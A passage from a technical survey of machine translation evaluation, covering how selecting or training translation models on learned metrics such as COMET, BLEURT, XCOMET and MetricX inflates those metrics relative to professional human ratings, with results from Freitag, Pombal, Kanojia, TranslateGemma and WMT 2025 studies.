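| Adequacy and coverage both up | Adopt the optimised model. Credit the reward only if the model also beats the one trained on a different reward. | Adopt the model, and look for a metric that can detect the improvement. |
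| One up, the other flat | Adopt the model, but claim a gain only on the criterion that rose. | Adopt the model with the same limited claim, and don't use this metric to choose later versions. |
| Both flat | Claim no gain. Test another checkpoint or change the reward. | Keep the unoptimised model. Check whether training changed the outputs at all. |
| One up, the other down | Keep the unoptimised model unless the plan accepted this trade-off. Test a milder checkpoint. | Apply the same rule, and score the two criteria separately from now on. |
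| One down, the other flat or down | Reject the model. Test a milder checkpoint, and read the items where the metric rose most. | Reject the model, and look for a fault in training. |
| Either one inconclusive | Collect more ratings if the plan allows it. Otherwise report that the study could not decide. | Do the same. A flat metric is not evidence that people would see no change. |

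## Translations selected by a metric, and the use of a second metric as a check

Metric-based selection leaves the translation system unchanged, so any difference in human ratings comes from how the outputs are chosen. Since 2021, several teams have asked professional translators to rate outputs selected this way. Their findings range from clear improvement to clear harm. Developers who can't afford human ratings each time often select with one metric and evaluate with another, and some of the same studies can be used to test whether that works.

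### How MBR decoding chooses a translation

Ideally, MBR decoding would keep the candidate with the highest expected score against the translations that people would write. Nobody knows those probabilities, so the system's own samples take the place of human translations. If H is the set of samples and u(h, y) is the metric's score for candidate h with y as the reference, the chosen translation is

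ĥ = arg max (1/|H|) · Σ u(h, y),

where the sum runs over all y in H and the maximum over all h in H. With 1,000 samples, this takes a million metric scores per sentence, whereas selection with a QE metric takes 1,000.

The formula favours content that most samples share, so it can also favour an omission that most samples share. Suppose a system produces these three translations of the Bonn sentence, and a metric gives them the invented scores below.

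| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The train to Bonn is not running today. | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| B: The train to Bonn isn't running today. | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| C: The train to Bonn is not running today because of the storm. | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

MBR decoding keeps A, although only C is complete.

*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) lists three risks. The first is that the samples may differ from what people would write, and the second is that the metric is unreliable when its "reference" is a poor machine translation. Researchers can test for both by scoring the selected outputs against human references. The third risk is that people dislike an output even though it scores well against a human reference, which only human raters can detect.

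### What professional translators found

Freitag and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence and used several metrics to select among them. The baseline was beam search. Professional translators then annotated the results with MQM, where a lower score is better. In the table for English to German, chrF counts matching character sequences, and YiSi compares numerical representations of words.

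| Selected with | That metric's score, beam search → selected | MQM score (beam search: 2.03) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed BLEU | 34.2 → 34.8 | 1.86 |
| chrF | 62.5 → 64.1 | 2.14 |
| YiSi | 85.3 → 86.0 | 2.45 |
| BLEURT, first version | 26.8 → 50.0 | 1.57 |
| BLEURT, second version | 71.6 → 79.0 | 1.66 |

Each metric's score rose when that metric was used to select translations, but only selection with the two BLEURT versions led to a significant improvement in the human evaluation, with about a fifth fewer error points. With chrF and YiSi, the annotators recorded more errors than with beam search. From German to English, selecting with the second BLEURT version lowered the error score from 0.35 to 0.27, but this difference was not significant.

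Even where BLEURT scores and the annotators' ratings changed in the same direction, BLEURT overstated the gain. The second version of BLEURT scored the German output selected with it at 79.0 and a human translation of the same texts at 75.6. But the annotators gave the human translation a much lower error score, 0.39 against 1.66 for the selected output.

The error categories suggest that coverage improved. Major omissions in German fell from 18 to 7 with the second BLEURT version, and major mistranslations fell from 70 to 58. But the omission counts are small, and Freitag and colleagues left out categories that had hardly changed, so the published breakdown mainly shows the categories that did.

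In two further tests in the same study, human ratings fell as the metric rose. With samples from a system a quarter of the size, selection raised BLEURT from 69.7 to 70.5, but professionals' ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 fell from 4.31 to 3.55. Selecting the larger system's samples with COMET-QE, the QE version of COMET, raised that metric from 36.0 to 60.6 and lowered the rating from 4.47 to 4.05. Selecting with a newer version of COMET-QE lowered the rating to 3.44. Freitag and colleagues found that some of these translations contained serious errors or were unrelated to the source. Random samples include a few such translations, and MBR decoding gives them low scores because they differ from the other samples. A QE metric scores each candidate alone, so it can't use this difference to reject them.

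*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports a similar failure on other systems. Professional translators rated 300 sentences from each of four test sets on a scale from 1 to 5. The table compares beam search with selection by COMET-QE.

| Test set | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, large system | 0.580 → 0.601 | 0.738 → 0.746 | 36.0 → 29.8 | 4.28 → 4.19 |
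| English to Russian, large system | 0.536 → 0.621 | 0.695 → 0.713 | 23.9 → 20.3 | 3.62 → 3.25 |
| English to German, small system | 0.303 → 0.407 | 0.664 → 0.685 | 29.1 → 27.4 | 3.68 → 3.67 |
| English to French, small system | 0.481 → 0.555 | 0.653 → 0.663 | 38.1 → 35.6 | 3.92 → 3.63 |

BLEURT was not used to select these translations, so it was a plausible second metric. Its score rose on all four test sets, while the human rating fell on three and barely changed on the fourth. A developer who used BLEURT to confirm the COMET gain would have adopted a worse system.

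MBR decoding with COMET did better in the same study. The ratings rose significantly for the two small systems, from 3.68 to 3.79 and from 3.92 to 4.05, but hardly changed for the two large ones, although COMET rose in all four cases. Another method combined several QE metrics with the system's own probability, using weights that maximised COMET on separate data. For the large Russian system, this method significantly raised an MQM-based quality score, from 79.8 to 86.0, and roughly halved the number of wrongly chosen words.

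A later study, *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024), used a much stronger source of candidates. It generated 128 translations of each source with Gemini 1.0 Pro, a general language model from Google. MetricX predicts an error score, so lower is better. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word at each step, had an average MetricX score of 1.58 over 14 language pairs. MBR decoding with MetricX lowered this to 0.66, a 58 per cent fall in predicted error.

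Raters then used MQM to annotate 400 segments in each of six language pairs, and the same rater judged every translation of a given source. Selection with a single metric was no better than greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that selecting this way may favour fluent but inaccurate candidates, which would reduce adequacy.

They did find a significant gain in human evaluation when they selected with several metrics at once. Each metric ranked the 128 candidates, and they chose the candidate with the best average rank. The most successful combination included both learned and word-matching metrics. A candidate that scores well because of an error in one metric will usually rank lower on metrics without that error, so it is less likely to be chosen.

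Differences in the candidates may explain part of the disagreement between these studies. Freitag and colleagues' small system did worse with random samples, while the small systems in *Quality-Aware Decoding* improved with candidates from beam search, which are all fairly probable translations. Gemini's greedy output may also have had fewer errors for selection to remove. Neither explanation is certain, because the studies also used different metrics and baselines.

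### Metric interference

If the selecting metric overstates the gain, the obvious remedy is to evaluate with another one. Pombal and colleagues tested how far this helps. They generated 20 candidates per source with Tower-v2, a language model for translation, and applied MBR decoding. These are their English-to-Chinese results:

| Output | COMET | BLEURT | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
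|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| Selected with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| Selected with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 1.29 | 38.91 |

In one translation direction, selecting translations with COMET improved XCOMET and MetricX scores but lowered BLEURT slightly and chrF a lot. Whether the selection appears to help therefore depends on which metric a developer checks. BLEURT fell only in this direction, and rose in the three others that Pombal and colleagues tested.

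Interference is milder when a metric only filters the training data. Pombal and colleagues used a QE metric to select 80,000 sentence pairs from 10 million, then trained a small language model on them. For English to Chinese, each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on data selected with that metric, but scores from both learned and word-matching metrics were mostly higher with filtering than with random selection.

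#### Segment by segment

Averages do not show where the disagreement comes from, so Pombal and colleagues looked at the change in COMET and chrF on each segment. They first measured the change from the 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2 to the 70-billion one, both using greedy decoding. COMET played no part in this improvement, and the two metrics agreed on the direction of change for more than 70 per cent of segments. They then compared the smaller model's COMET-selected output with its greedy output. Agreement fell to about 63 per cent, and on roughly a third of segments COMET rose while chrF fell.

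A line fitted through the second set of points has the form

ΔCOMET = a + b · ΔchrF,

and the intercept a was almost 2 points. COMET therefore rose by about 2 points even where chrF did not change. By itself, this doesn't prove that COMET was wrong, since it might have detected improvements that chrF misses. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that word-matching metrics may be biased against outputs selected by learned ones.

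They therefore made a similar comparison with human ratings, using English-to-Chinese data from WMT 2024. They compared the larger Tower-v2 with COMET selection to GPT-4, which had no interference. For each translation, they calculated how much its COMET and human scores differed from those of four other systems that had not used COMET. For the same difference in human score, the selected translations had a larger COMET advantage than GPT-4's. Tower-v2 and GPT-4 differ in more than selection, so this comparison is less controlled than the one with greedy decoding, but the distortion is in the same direction.

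#### Why a related metric inherits the error

When Pombal and colleagues selected translations with BLEURT instead, COMET's scores were distorted in the same way, though less strongly. Learned metrics have similar training data and architectures, so they tend to make similar errors.

The noise model from the section on over-optimisation can be extended to show the effect. Suppose two metrics on the same scale each equal true quality plus an error, M₁ = Q + e₁ and M₂ = Q + e₂. The errors are independent of quality and have the same variance σ_e², and their correlation with each other is ρ. If everything is normally distributed, selecting on M₁ raises any quantity in proportion to its covariance with M₁. The gains in M₁, M₂ and true quality are then in the ratio

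(σ_Q² + σ_e²) : (σ_Q² + ρ · σ_e²) : σ_Q².

Let the variance of quality be 1 and the variance of each error be 3.

| Correlation of errors, ρ | Gain in selecting metric | Gain in second metric | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 4 | −0.5 | 1 |

If the two metrics' errors are independent, the second metric shows the true gain on average. At an error correlation of 0.5, it shows two and a half times the true gain. In the last row, the second metric falls although quality has improved. Pombal and colleagues suspect this bias in word-matching metrics.

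The ordinary correlation between two metrics is not an estimate of ρ, because metrics also correlate when both measure quality well. In the English-to-Chinese data, COMET had similar correlations with MetricX (0.69) and chrF (0.67), yet selecting translations with COMET raised MetricX's quality scores and lowered chrF scores. Estimating ρ requires human ratings, preferably of selected outputs, because selection can change the correlation as well as the scores.

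#### Converting a score difference into a preference

In *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024), Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues studied how the difference between two systems' metric scores relates to the chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. According to Pombal and colleagues, that study's conversion equates a difference of almost 2 COMET points with a 95 per cent chance.

Such a conversion fails when the metric has selected the translations, because selection adds points that no reader would notice. Suppose selection alone inflates COMET by 1 point. Of the 1.16 points gained in the English-to-Chinese test, only 0.16 would reflect better translation, but the conversion would treat all 1.16 as real. A developer cannot subtract the inflation, because its size depends on the system, the candidates and the metric. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues themselves advise against evaluating a system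 with a metric that also shaped it.

#### Language models as judges

A language model that scores translations might seem a more independent check. Pombal and colleagues tried two on Chinese-to-English translation. Prometheus 2 is a general-purpose judge, and InstructScore also explains the errors behind its score. Higher scores are better for both.

| Output | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
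|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| Selected with COMET | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
| Selected with Prometheus 2 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| Selected with InstructScore | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

Each judge's score rose most when that judge was used to select the translations. COMET scores fell when either judge was used, so the judges are open to interference too. Both judges' scores rose slightly when COMET was used for selection, but no human ratings exist for these outputs to show whether the translations had improved. The experiment does not show how the much stronger language models now available would perform as judges. They may also have another bias, since earlier research has found that language models tend to score their own output higher than equally good output from others. This is a reason for developers not to use the same model to translate and to judge.

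### MINTADJUST

Instead of replacing the selecting metric, Pombal and colleagues tried to correct its scores. Their method, MINTADJUST, estimates the COMET score a translation would have received if COMET had not helped to choose it. It has four steps:

1. Take translations from at least one system that did not use COMET, and score every segment with COMET and several other metrics. The main experiment used chrF, XCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi, a QE metric from the COMET family.
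2. Train a regression model to predict the COMET score of a segment from its other scores. Pombal and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees.
3. Score the COMET-selected translations with the other metrics only, and let the regression model predict a COMET score for each.
4. Average the predictions, and use that average in place of the system's measured COMET score.

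If selecting translations by COMET has raised a segment's COMET score but not its other scores, the predicted COMET score will be lower than the measured one. The method requires no human ratings.

Pombal and colleagues tested it with human ratings on 11 language pairs from WMT 2024. They compared Tower-v2, with its translations selected by COMET, against the other systems and measured soft pairwise accuracy, the average of 1 − |p_h − p_m|. For each pair of systems, p_h is the p-value for one being better than the other according to human ratings, and p_m is the equivalent according to the metric. If the two p-values are 0.05 and 0.25, the pair scores 0.80.

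| Metric | Against all systems | Against three strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The correction made no practical difference in the comparison against all systems and helped slightly in the comparison against GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. COMET had been used to select the outputs, yet its scores agreed with human judgements at least as well as those of XCOMET and MetricX, so switching to another good metric gained nothing here.

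Accuracy rose to 0.866 when Pombal and colleagues trained the regression on all the other systems and used only reference-based metrics as input. They tried many combinations on the same test set, so the best result is probably partly due to luck.

The method also has limits that more data would not remove. XCOMET and MetricX share some of COMET's errors, so their scores for the selected outputs are also inflated, and the correction will usually be too small. If selection produces a real improvement that only COMET detects, the regression will discard it. The method also requires knowing which metric interfered. The experiments covered a single system and a single selecting metric, and Pombal and colleagues say that too little human-rated data exists to study other cases.

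### Errors that several metrics miss

Averages can also hide rare but serious errors. In 2022, Amrhein and Sennrich used MBR decoding to look for weaknesses in COMET. According to *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026), they found that with enough candidates, COMET selection returned untranslated copies of the source and translations with wrong numbers. The experiment was designed to expose such faults, so it does not show whether an average COMET gain would match a gain in human judgements.

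Kanojia and colleagues ran into a similar problem by accident. The organisers of WMT 2026 had no human references for 10 language pairs, so the team built substitutes from machine translations for these pairs and six others. Seven models, five of them run with several prompts, produced 80,063 candidates for 3,277 documents. The team scored them with QE versions of MetricX, CometKiwi and XCOMET. Their first procedure ranked the candidates by MetricX and by CometKiwi and kept the one with the best average rank.

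A language-identification program flagged 154 of the selected documents as in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms, in which it mistook Indonesian for Malay. Most of the others were fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the target was Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. Of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 54 were in another language, nearly always Russian.

In one example, a Russian candidate for a Kazakh document had the best score on all three metrics, so no reweighting of the metrics would have rejected it. Adding a form of MBR decoding, which compared the top three candidates with one another, still left 87 flagged documents. When several candidates are in the same wrong language, each one serves as a reference that raises the others' scores.

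The remedy was a direct check on the language. Kanojia and colleagues standardised each candidate's MetricX score within its document and subtracted a penalty,

F = z − 3p,

where z is the standardised score and p is the identifier's confidence that the language is wrong (zero if it is right). In the Kazakh example, the Russian candidate fell from 0.82 to −2.18, below a correct Kazakh one at 0.71. With the penalty, the number of flagged documents dropped to zero. The average MetricX score was also slightly better than under the first procedure, at 4.01 instead of 4.07.

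The selected translations then competed as if they came from an ordinary system. Human annotators scored 7,666 segments with ESA, and the selection averaged 75.8 out of 100, which placed it thirteenth of 44 systems. The result depended heavily on which model had produced each selected translation.

| Source of the selected candidate | Segments | Selected translation | Gemini 3.1 Pro's entry, same segments |
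|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,912 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| Smaller open models | 2,541 | 65.2 | 82.5 |

Gemini's scores are almost the same in both rows, so the second group of texts was not harder to translate. Across both rows, the selection averages 75.9 and Gemini's entry 82.7, so annotators rated translations chosen from up to 26 candidates per document below those from one strong model. On MetricX, where lower is better, the selection scored 4.01, ahead of the best single closed model in the pool at 4.49.

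TranslateGemma had the best average MetricX score of the seven models, but annotators gave its selected candidates an average of only 54.1 per document, against 80.9 for Gemini's. Google had used a version of MetricX as a reward in training TranslateGemma, so the low score may reflect interference from training as well as from selection. Kanojia and colleagues warn that the selecting metrics may already have influenced the models in the pool, but they did not test whether this explains TranslateGemma's result.

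They had also examined the metrics beforehand on human ratings from 2025. Across all 80,063 candidates, the three metrics correlated strongly, at 0.79 to 0.87, mainly because all three scored usable translations above broken ones. On the best human-rated translation of each paragraph, the correlation with human scores was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for XCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. When comparing two translations of the same segment, each metric matched the human preference only 56 to 58 per cent of the time.

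Despite these faults, the selected translations worked well as references for ranking systems. On segments that also had a human translation, chrF rankings based on the selected references had a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with the human judges' ranking, compared with 0.82 for rankings based on the human references. But GPT-5.5, which supplied 23 per cent of the selected references, had the highest chrF score of any system, while human judges ranked it eighth.

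### When a second metric is informative

A second metric can reveal gross failure. When Freitag and colleagues used COMET-QE to select from random samples, some outputs were unrelated to the source, and the first version of BLEURT fell from 26.8 to 10.2. In *Quality-Aware Decoding*, where the candidates were more plausible and the harm subtler, BLEURT rose. So a sharp fall in a related metric is a strong reason to read the outputs, but a rise is weak evidence of improvement.

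A word-matching metric such as BLEU has less in common with the learned metrics, but drops in its score are hard to interpret. When Freitag and colleagues used BLEURT to select translations, BLEU fell by 8.9 points for the large system, whose human ratings rose, and by 10.4 points for the small one, whose ratings dropped sharply. These drops are too similar for a BLEU threshold to separate the two cases reliably.

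Selecting with several metrics, as Kovacs and colleagues did, can produce better translations, but once chrF or BLEURT has helped to choose the output, its score is also subject to interference and becomes a less reliable check. Simple tests for a specific fault, such as identifying the language or comparing the numbers in the source and the translation, are more dependable, and they are easy to add to the selection procedure. However, they cover only faults that someone has thought of, and a missing clause about a storm is harder to detect automatically than a Russian sentence in a Kazakh document.

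A second metric that gives one overall score also can't show whether adequacy or coverage improved. The best evidence on coverage in these studies is the fall from 18 to 7 major omissions, which came from annotators who marked omissions as a separate error type.

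## Translation models trained on a metric: what human evaluations found

Training on a metric changes the model itself, so the fairest test is to have people rate its translations before and after training. The 2021 BLEURT test did this but used too few items to be conclusive. Later comparisons that used XCOMET and MetricX as rewards mostly found better human ratings after training, though some models scored higher on the metric and got lower ratings from people.

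### XCOMET as a reward for each word

XCOMET gives a translation an overall score and marks the errors it detects as minor, major or critical. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, by Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, uses these marks to give every token its own reward. A correct token gets 8, and a token inside a minor, major or critical error gets 4, 2 or 1 respectively. Training raises the expected total reward.

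The total depends on length as well as errors. If each word is one token, "The train to Bonn is not running today because of the storm" scores 12 × 8 = 96. If the translation gives "a strike" as the reason and XCOMET marks "strike" as a major error, it scores 11 × 8 + 2 = 90. A translation that leaves out the reason contains no wrong word but scores only 8 × 8 = 64. This discourages omissions, but it could also encourage padding, because even a badly wrong token adds to the total. Ramos and colleagues say their training method reduces the bias towards length by limiting the size of each update.

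They chose these weights with automatic metrics. On an English-to-French test, the usual MQM penalties (0, −1, −5 and −25) gave an XCOMET score of 91.01, slightly below the 91.07 of the model before reinforcement learning. The weights from 8 to 1 raised the score to 92.17.

For the human evaluation, they fine-tuned NLLB, an open translation model, on human translations from English to German. They trained one model from this baseline with a single XCOMET score per sentence as its reward, and another with the token rewards. A further model used contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse translations without reinforcement learning. XCOMET scores determined which translation in each pair was treated as better. Two professional translators then rated the outputs for 200 randomly chosen source texts on a scale from 0 to 100.

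| English to German, WMT 2018 | XCOMET | BLEURT | Translator 1 | Translator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned baseline | 94.97 | 76.35 | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| Sentence reward | 95.55 | 76.72 | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| Token rewards | 96.18 | 77.60 | 66.9 | 56.1 |
| CPO | 95.31 | 76.70 | 59.5 | 53.2 |
| Human reference | – | – | 76.0 | 60.0 |

Both translators scored the two reinforcement learning models 1.9 to 3.4 points above the baseline. They scored the CPO model 5.0 and 1.0 points below it, although its XCOMET score had risen. Its score on BLEURT, which was not used in training, also rose, so a developer who checked it would have been falsely reassured. The CPO model may have started from the original NLLB instead of the fine-tuned baseline, which would make that comparison less direct.

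XCOMET was also a poor guide to which reinforcement learning model was better. Token rewards raised the XCOMET score by 1.21 points and the sentence reward raised it by 0.58. However, one translator saw almost no difference between the two models, and the other preferred the model trained with the sentence reward by 1.5 points.

Ramos and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores. If the difference between a translator's scores for two translations of the same source has a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95 per cent interval for the average difference over 200 sources would extend about 2.8 points either side. On that assumption, most of the individual gains over the baseline could be due to chance, but the first translator's 5-point drop for CPO could not. The two translators agree on the direction of every change from the baseline, but this strengthens the evidence only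 a little, because they rated the same sources.

A second evaluation tested whether token rewards help most with long texts. It used Tower, a language model adapted for translation, and English-to-German texts from WMT 2024, with 50 from each band of source length. The model with token rewards averaged 82.6 points, 2.3 more than the model with the sentence reward, and its XCOMET score was 1.4 points higher. The advantage was clearest on the longer texts. The evaluation did not include the model from before reinforcement learning, so it does not show how much either reward improved that model.

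One of the published examples suggests what the translators valued. The source begins "I'm splurging on a new set of frames". The sentence-reward model wrote that the speaker had bought new glasses, losing the idea of a treat, which the token-reward model kept with "Ich gönne mir". The human score rose from 76 to 92, while XCOMET rose only from 95.2 to 95.5 and chrF fell. Ramos and colleagues picked such examples to show that a fall in chrF need not mean a worse translation, so the examples are not typical. The translators gave only an overall score, and nobody counted how often a translation recovered lost meaning in this way.

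### TranslateGemma in ten language pairs

Google's TranslateGemma tests reward optimisation on a larger scale, though with more changes at once. Its starting point was Gemma 3, a general language model. Google first fine-tuned it, mostly on translations that MetricX had selected, and then applied reinforcement learning with five rewards. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, these were

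- MetricX, used without a reference
- AutoMQM, a language model that marks error spans in the manner of an MQM annotator, also without a reference
- chrF, measured against machine-made references
- a language model that marks unnatural wording
- a general reward model for tasks such as reasoning and following instructions.

The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, improved its average MetricX score from 4.04 to 3.09 (lower is better) on a test set covering 55 language pairs. Its score on COMET, which was not used as a reward, rose from 83.1 to 84.4. Professional translators used MQM to annotate outputs in ten language pairs, on literary, news and social media texts from WMT 2025. The same person judged all three systems on each document.

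MetricX predicts MQM penalties on a scale from 0 to 25, so its scores and the human ones are in similar units. But the MetricX scores come from the earlier test set, so they cover different texts. Google published no MetricX scores for the last three pairs. Each cell below gives the scores for Gemma 3 27B, TranslateGemma 27B and TranslateGemma 12B, in that order.

| Language pair | MetricX | Human MQM score |
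|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 2.60 / 1.88 / 2.17 | 2.5 / 1.8 / 2.0 |
| English to German | 1.63 / 1.19 / 1.36 | 2.2 / 2.3 / 3.2 |
| English to Marathi | 4.11 / 3.17 / 3.47 | 4.7 / 3.1 / 4.6 |
| English to Korean | 3.43 / 2.81 / 2.97 | 3.8 / 3.1 / 4.6 |
| English to Swahili | 5.92 / 4.45 / 5.36 | 5.2 / 4.2 / 5.2 |
| English to Chinese | 2.47 / 1.86 / 2.07 | 7.4 / 6.3 / 8.4 |
| English to Serbian | 3.75 / 2.78 / 2.68 | 10.4 / 8.7 / 15.8 |
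| Czech to Ukrainian | – | 6.3 / 5.3 / 8.5 |
| Czech to German | – | 10.2 / 10.3 / 11.4 |
| Japanese to English | – | 11.6 / 13.4 / 15.7 |

Human judges mostly favoured the 27B model over Gemma 3. They gave it a lower error score in seven language pairs, about the same score in the two with German as the target, and a higher one for Japanese to English. In the seven pairs with both kinds of score, MetricX fell by 0.82 points on average and the human error score by 0.96. The improvement people saw was therefore at least as large as the improvement in MetricX, though they were judging harder texts, which left more errors to remove.

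The average result does not hold for every language pair. In English to German, the MetricX error score fell by 27 per cent, one of the largest relative drops in the table, but the annotators found no improvement. Gemma 3 already made few errors in that pair, so there may have been little to gain. That explanation doesn't fit Czech to German, where Gemma 3 made many errors and the human score didn't improve either.

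The decline in Japanese-to-English translation came from mistranslated names, while the other kinds of error became less frequent. A plausible reason is that a QE metric uses only the source and the output. The characters of a Japanese name can often be read in several ways, so checking the English spelling requires knowledge from outside the text. A reward that misses such errors does not train the model to avoid them.

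Google reports neither the number of annotated segments nor a margin of error, but the variation between language pairs gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty. The average improvement across the ten pairs is 0.58 points. If the pairs are treated as a random sample, the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 0.16 to a gain of 1.32. Without Japanese to English, it runs from a gain of about 0.4 to a gain of about 1.3.

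#### The smaller tuned model against the larger untuned one

The 12B model gives much stronger evidence that training can inflate a metric. Its average MetricX score was 3.60, better than Gemma 3 27B's 4.04, and the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* presents this as a gain in efficiency. The 12B model also scored higher on COMET, by 83.5 to 83.1. In the human evaluation, however, it was better than the 27B model in two language pairs, level in one and worse in seven, and its average error score was 1.5 points higher.

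For English to Serbian, MetricX rated the 12B model best of the three systems, but the annotators rated it worst by far. In terms of the curves that von Däniken and colleagues fitted, the same MetricX score seems to mean lower quality after training. Smaller models may also translate the difficult WMT 2025 texts less well, so the change of test set could explain part of the reversal.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the reward, because Google did not have people rate the model after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. Either stage could have caused the gains and the losses. Google also published only total MQM scores and the remark about names, without separate figures for omissions or additions.

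### A reward model that accepted invented content

Some developers train their own reward models. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one to tell GPT-4o's English translations of Chinese video subtitles from those of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. They then used it to improve the small model's subtitle translations for the platform Bilibili. The reward model is not a learned metric in the usual sense, because its training pairs came from machines instead of human raters.

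Although the reward model distinguished the two sources 99.5 per cent of the time, it was a bad training target. The reward rose throughout training, but the translations ended up worse than those of a model trained only to imitate GPT-4o on the same texts. Some earned high rewards despite containing material that was not in the source text. Output length did not reveal the problem. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to distribution shift. They say the reward model had been trained on only the small model's early mistakes and could not detect the new ones that training produced.

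Their remedy was to retrain the reward model on fresh outputs and repeat the process. The first round helped. In the second, the CometKiwi score rose from 66.27 to 66.49, but GPT-4o rated the translations less accurate (3.06, down from 3.28, on a scale from 1 to 4) and almost as complete as before (3.82, down from 3.86). If GPT-4o's ratings are reliable, the second round harmed adequacy much more than coverage.

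That condition matters because GPT-4o had also written the translations used as the standard. Li and colleagues asked three people to rate some subtitles and found that their average ratings were close to GPT-4o's. This supports using GPT-4o as a judge, but *RIVAL* includes no human comparison of the small model before and after training.

### Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT 2025

The most widely visible gap between metrics and people appeared in the WMT 2025 competition. With too many systems for people to rate, Kocmi and colleagues first ranked them automatically. For most language pairs they combined five scores, from XCOMET, MetricX, CometKiwi and two versions of the language-model metric GEMBA. They put each metric on a common scale with

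z = (x − median) / (best score − 25th percentile),

where x is a system's average on that metric. They then averaged the five values of z and rescaled the result so that the best system received 1 and the worst received the number of systems.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. Human annotators then rated about 18 systems in each of 16 pairs, using Error Span Annotation (ESA) in 14 pairs and Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) in two. Kocmi and colleagues write that Shy-hunyuan-MT performed considerably below the top systems in this human evaluation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first or tied for first among machine systems in 14 of the 16 pairs.

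The gap varied widely. In the table below, the first number in each cell is for Shy-hunyuan-MT and the second is for Gemini. Differences between systems in different clusters are statistically significant.

| From English to | Icelandic | Russian | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic score (1 is best) | 1.0 / 1.8 | 1.0 / 4.4 | 1.0 / 4.4 |
| Human score (0–100) | 63.2 / 77.6 | 80.2 / 83.4 | 78.7 / 79.4 |
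| Human cluster | 4th / 2nd | 2nd / 1st | 1st / 1st |
| Annotations per system | 404 | 400 | 430 |
| Annotators | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Agreement between annotators (correlation) | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT also tied for first place in Korean, and from English to Chinese it scored 88.2 against Gemini's 83.8. It ranked first in ten language pairs among openly released models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. When a translation researcher re-annotated 40 Serbian documents, it again placed near the top, producing 5 of the 15 error-free translations. The human evaluations support the metrics' high rating of the system, but not their ranking of it above all others.

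#### Did the reward overlap with the ranking?

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from training. They say Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers used reinforcement learning with a larger version of XCOMET and with GEMBA running on DeepSeek V3. Three of the five scores in the automatic ranking came from a smaller XCOMET and from GEMBA running on two other models, so this would be a clear case of metric interference. Their account is not entirely certain, because the organisers' own summary of the systems lists supervised fine-tuning and preference training for Shy-hunyuan-MT, but not reinforcement learning.

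Even if the overlap is real, the competition cannot show that it caused the gap, because nobody rated the same model without the metric-based training. Shy-hunyuan-MT also differs from Gemini in size, training data and other respects, any of which could affect how metrics and people score its output.

The same system came first in almost every language, which suggests a systematic cause rather than chance alone. The top system in a noisy ranking of about 40 will usually look better than it is, but independent errors would favour different systems in different languages.

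Maasai is an exception because the organisers did not trust learned metrics for that language and ranked systems only on a version of chrF. Shy-hunyuan-MT still ranked first on that metric but sixth in the human evaluation, and overlap with XCOMET and GEMBA cannot explain the difference. However, hardly any system produced usable Maasai, and even the human translation scored below 10 out of 100.

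The results for Egyptian Arabic suggest another possible cause. Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic score, but human judges gave it 3.2 out of 100, against 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, an error that QE metrics usually miss because they receive no label for the target language.

The screening also meant that people mostly rated systems that had scored well on automatic metrics, so they could find systems that a metric had overrated but had little chance of finding ones it had underrated.

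### Tuned models beside their base models

The WMT 2025 results allow some closer comparisons, because the organisers also entered the untuned versions of two models. CommandA-WMT is the language model Command A after preference training, with MBR decoding added. GemTrans is Gemma 3 27B after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a language model then edits its output. The organisers do not name the reward for either model in their summary. The table below covers the language pairs for which people rated both versions with ESA, except the one with Maasai.

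| Tuned system | Language pair | Automatic score, base → tuned (lower is better) | Human score, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommandA-WMT | English to Czech | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 |
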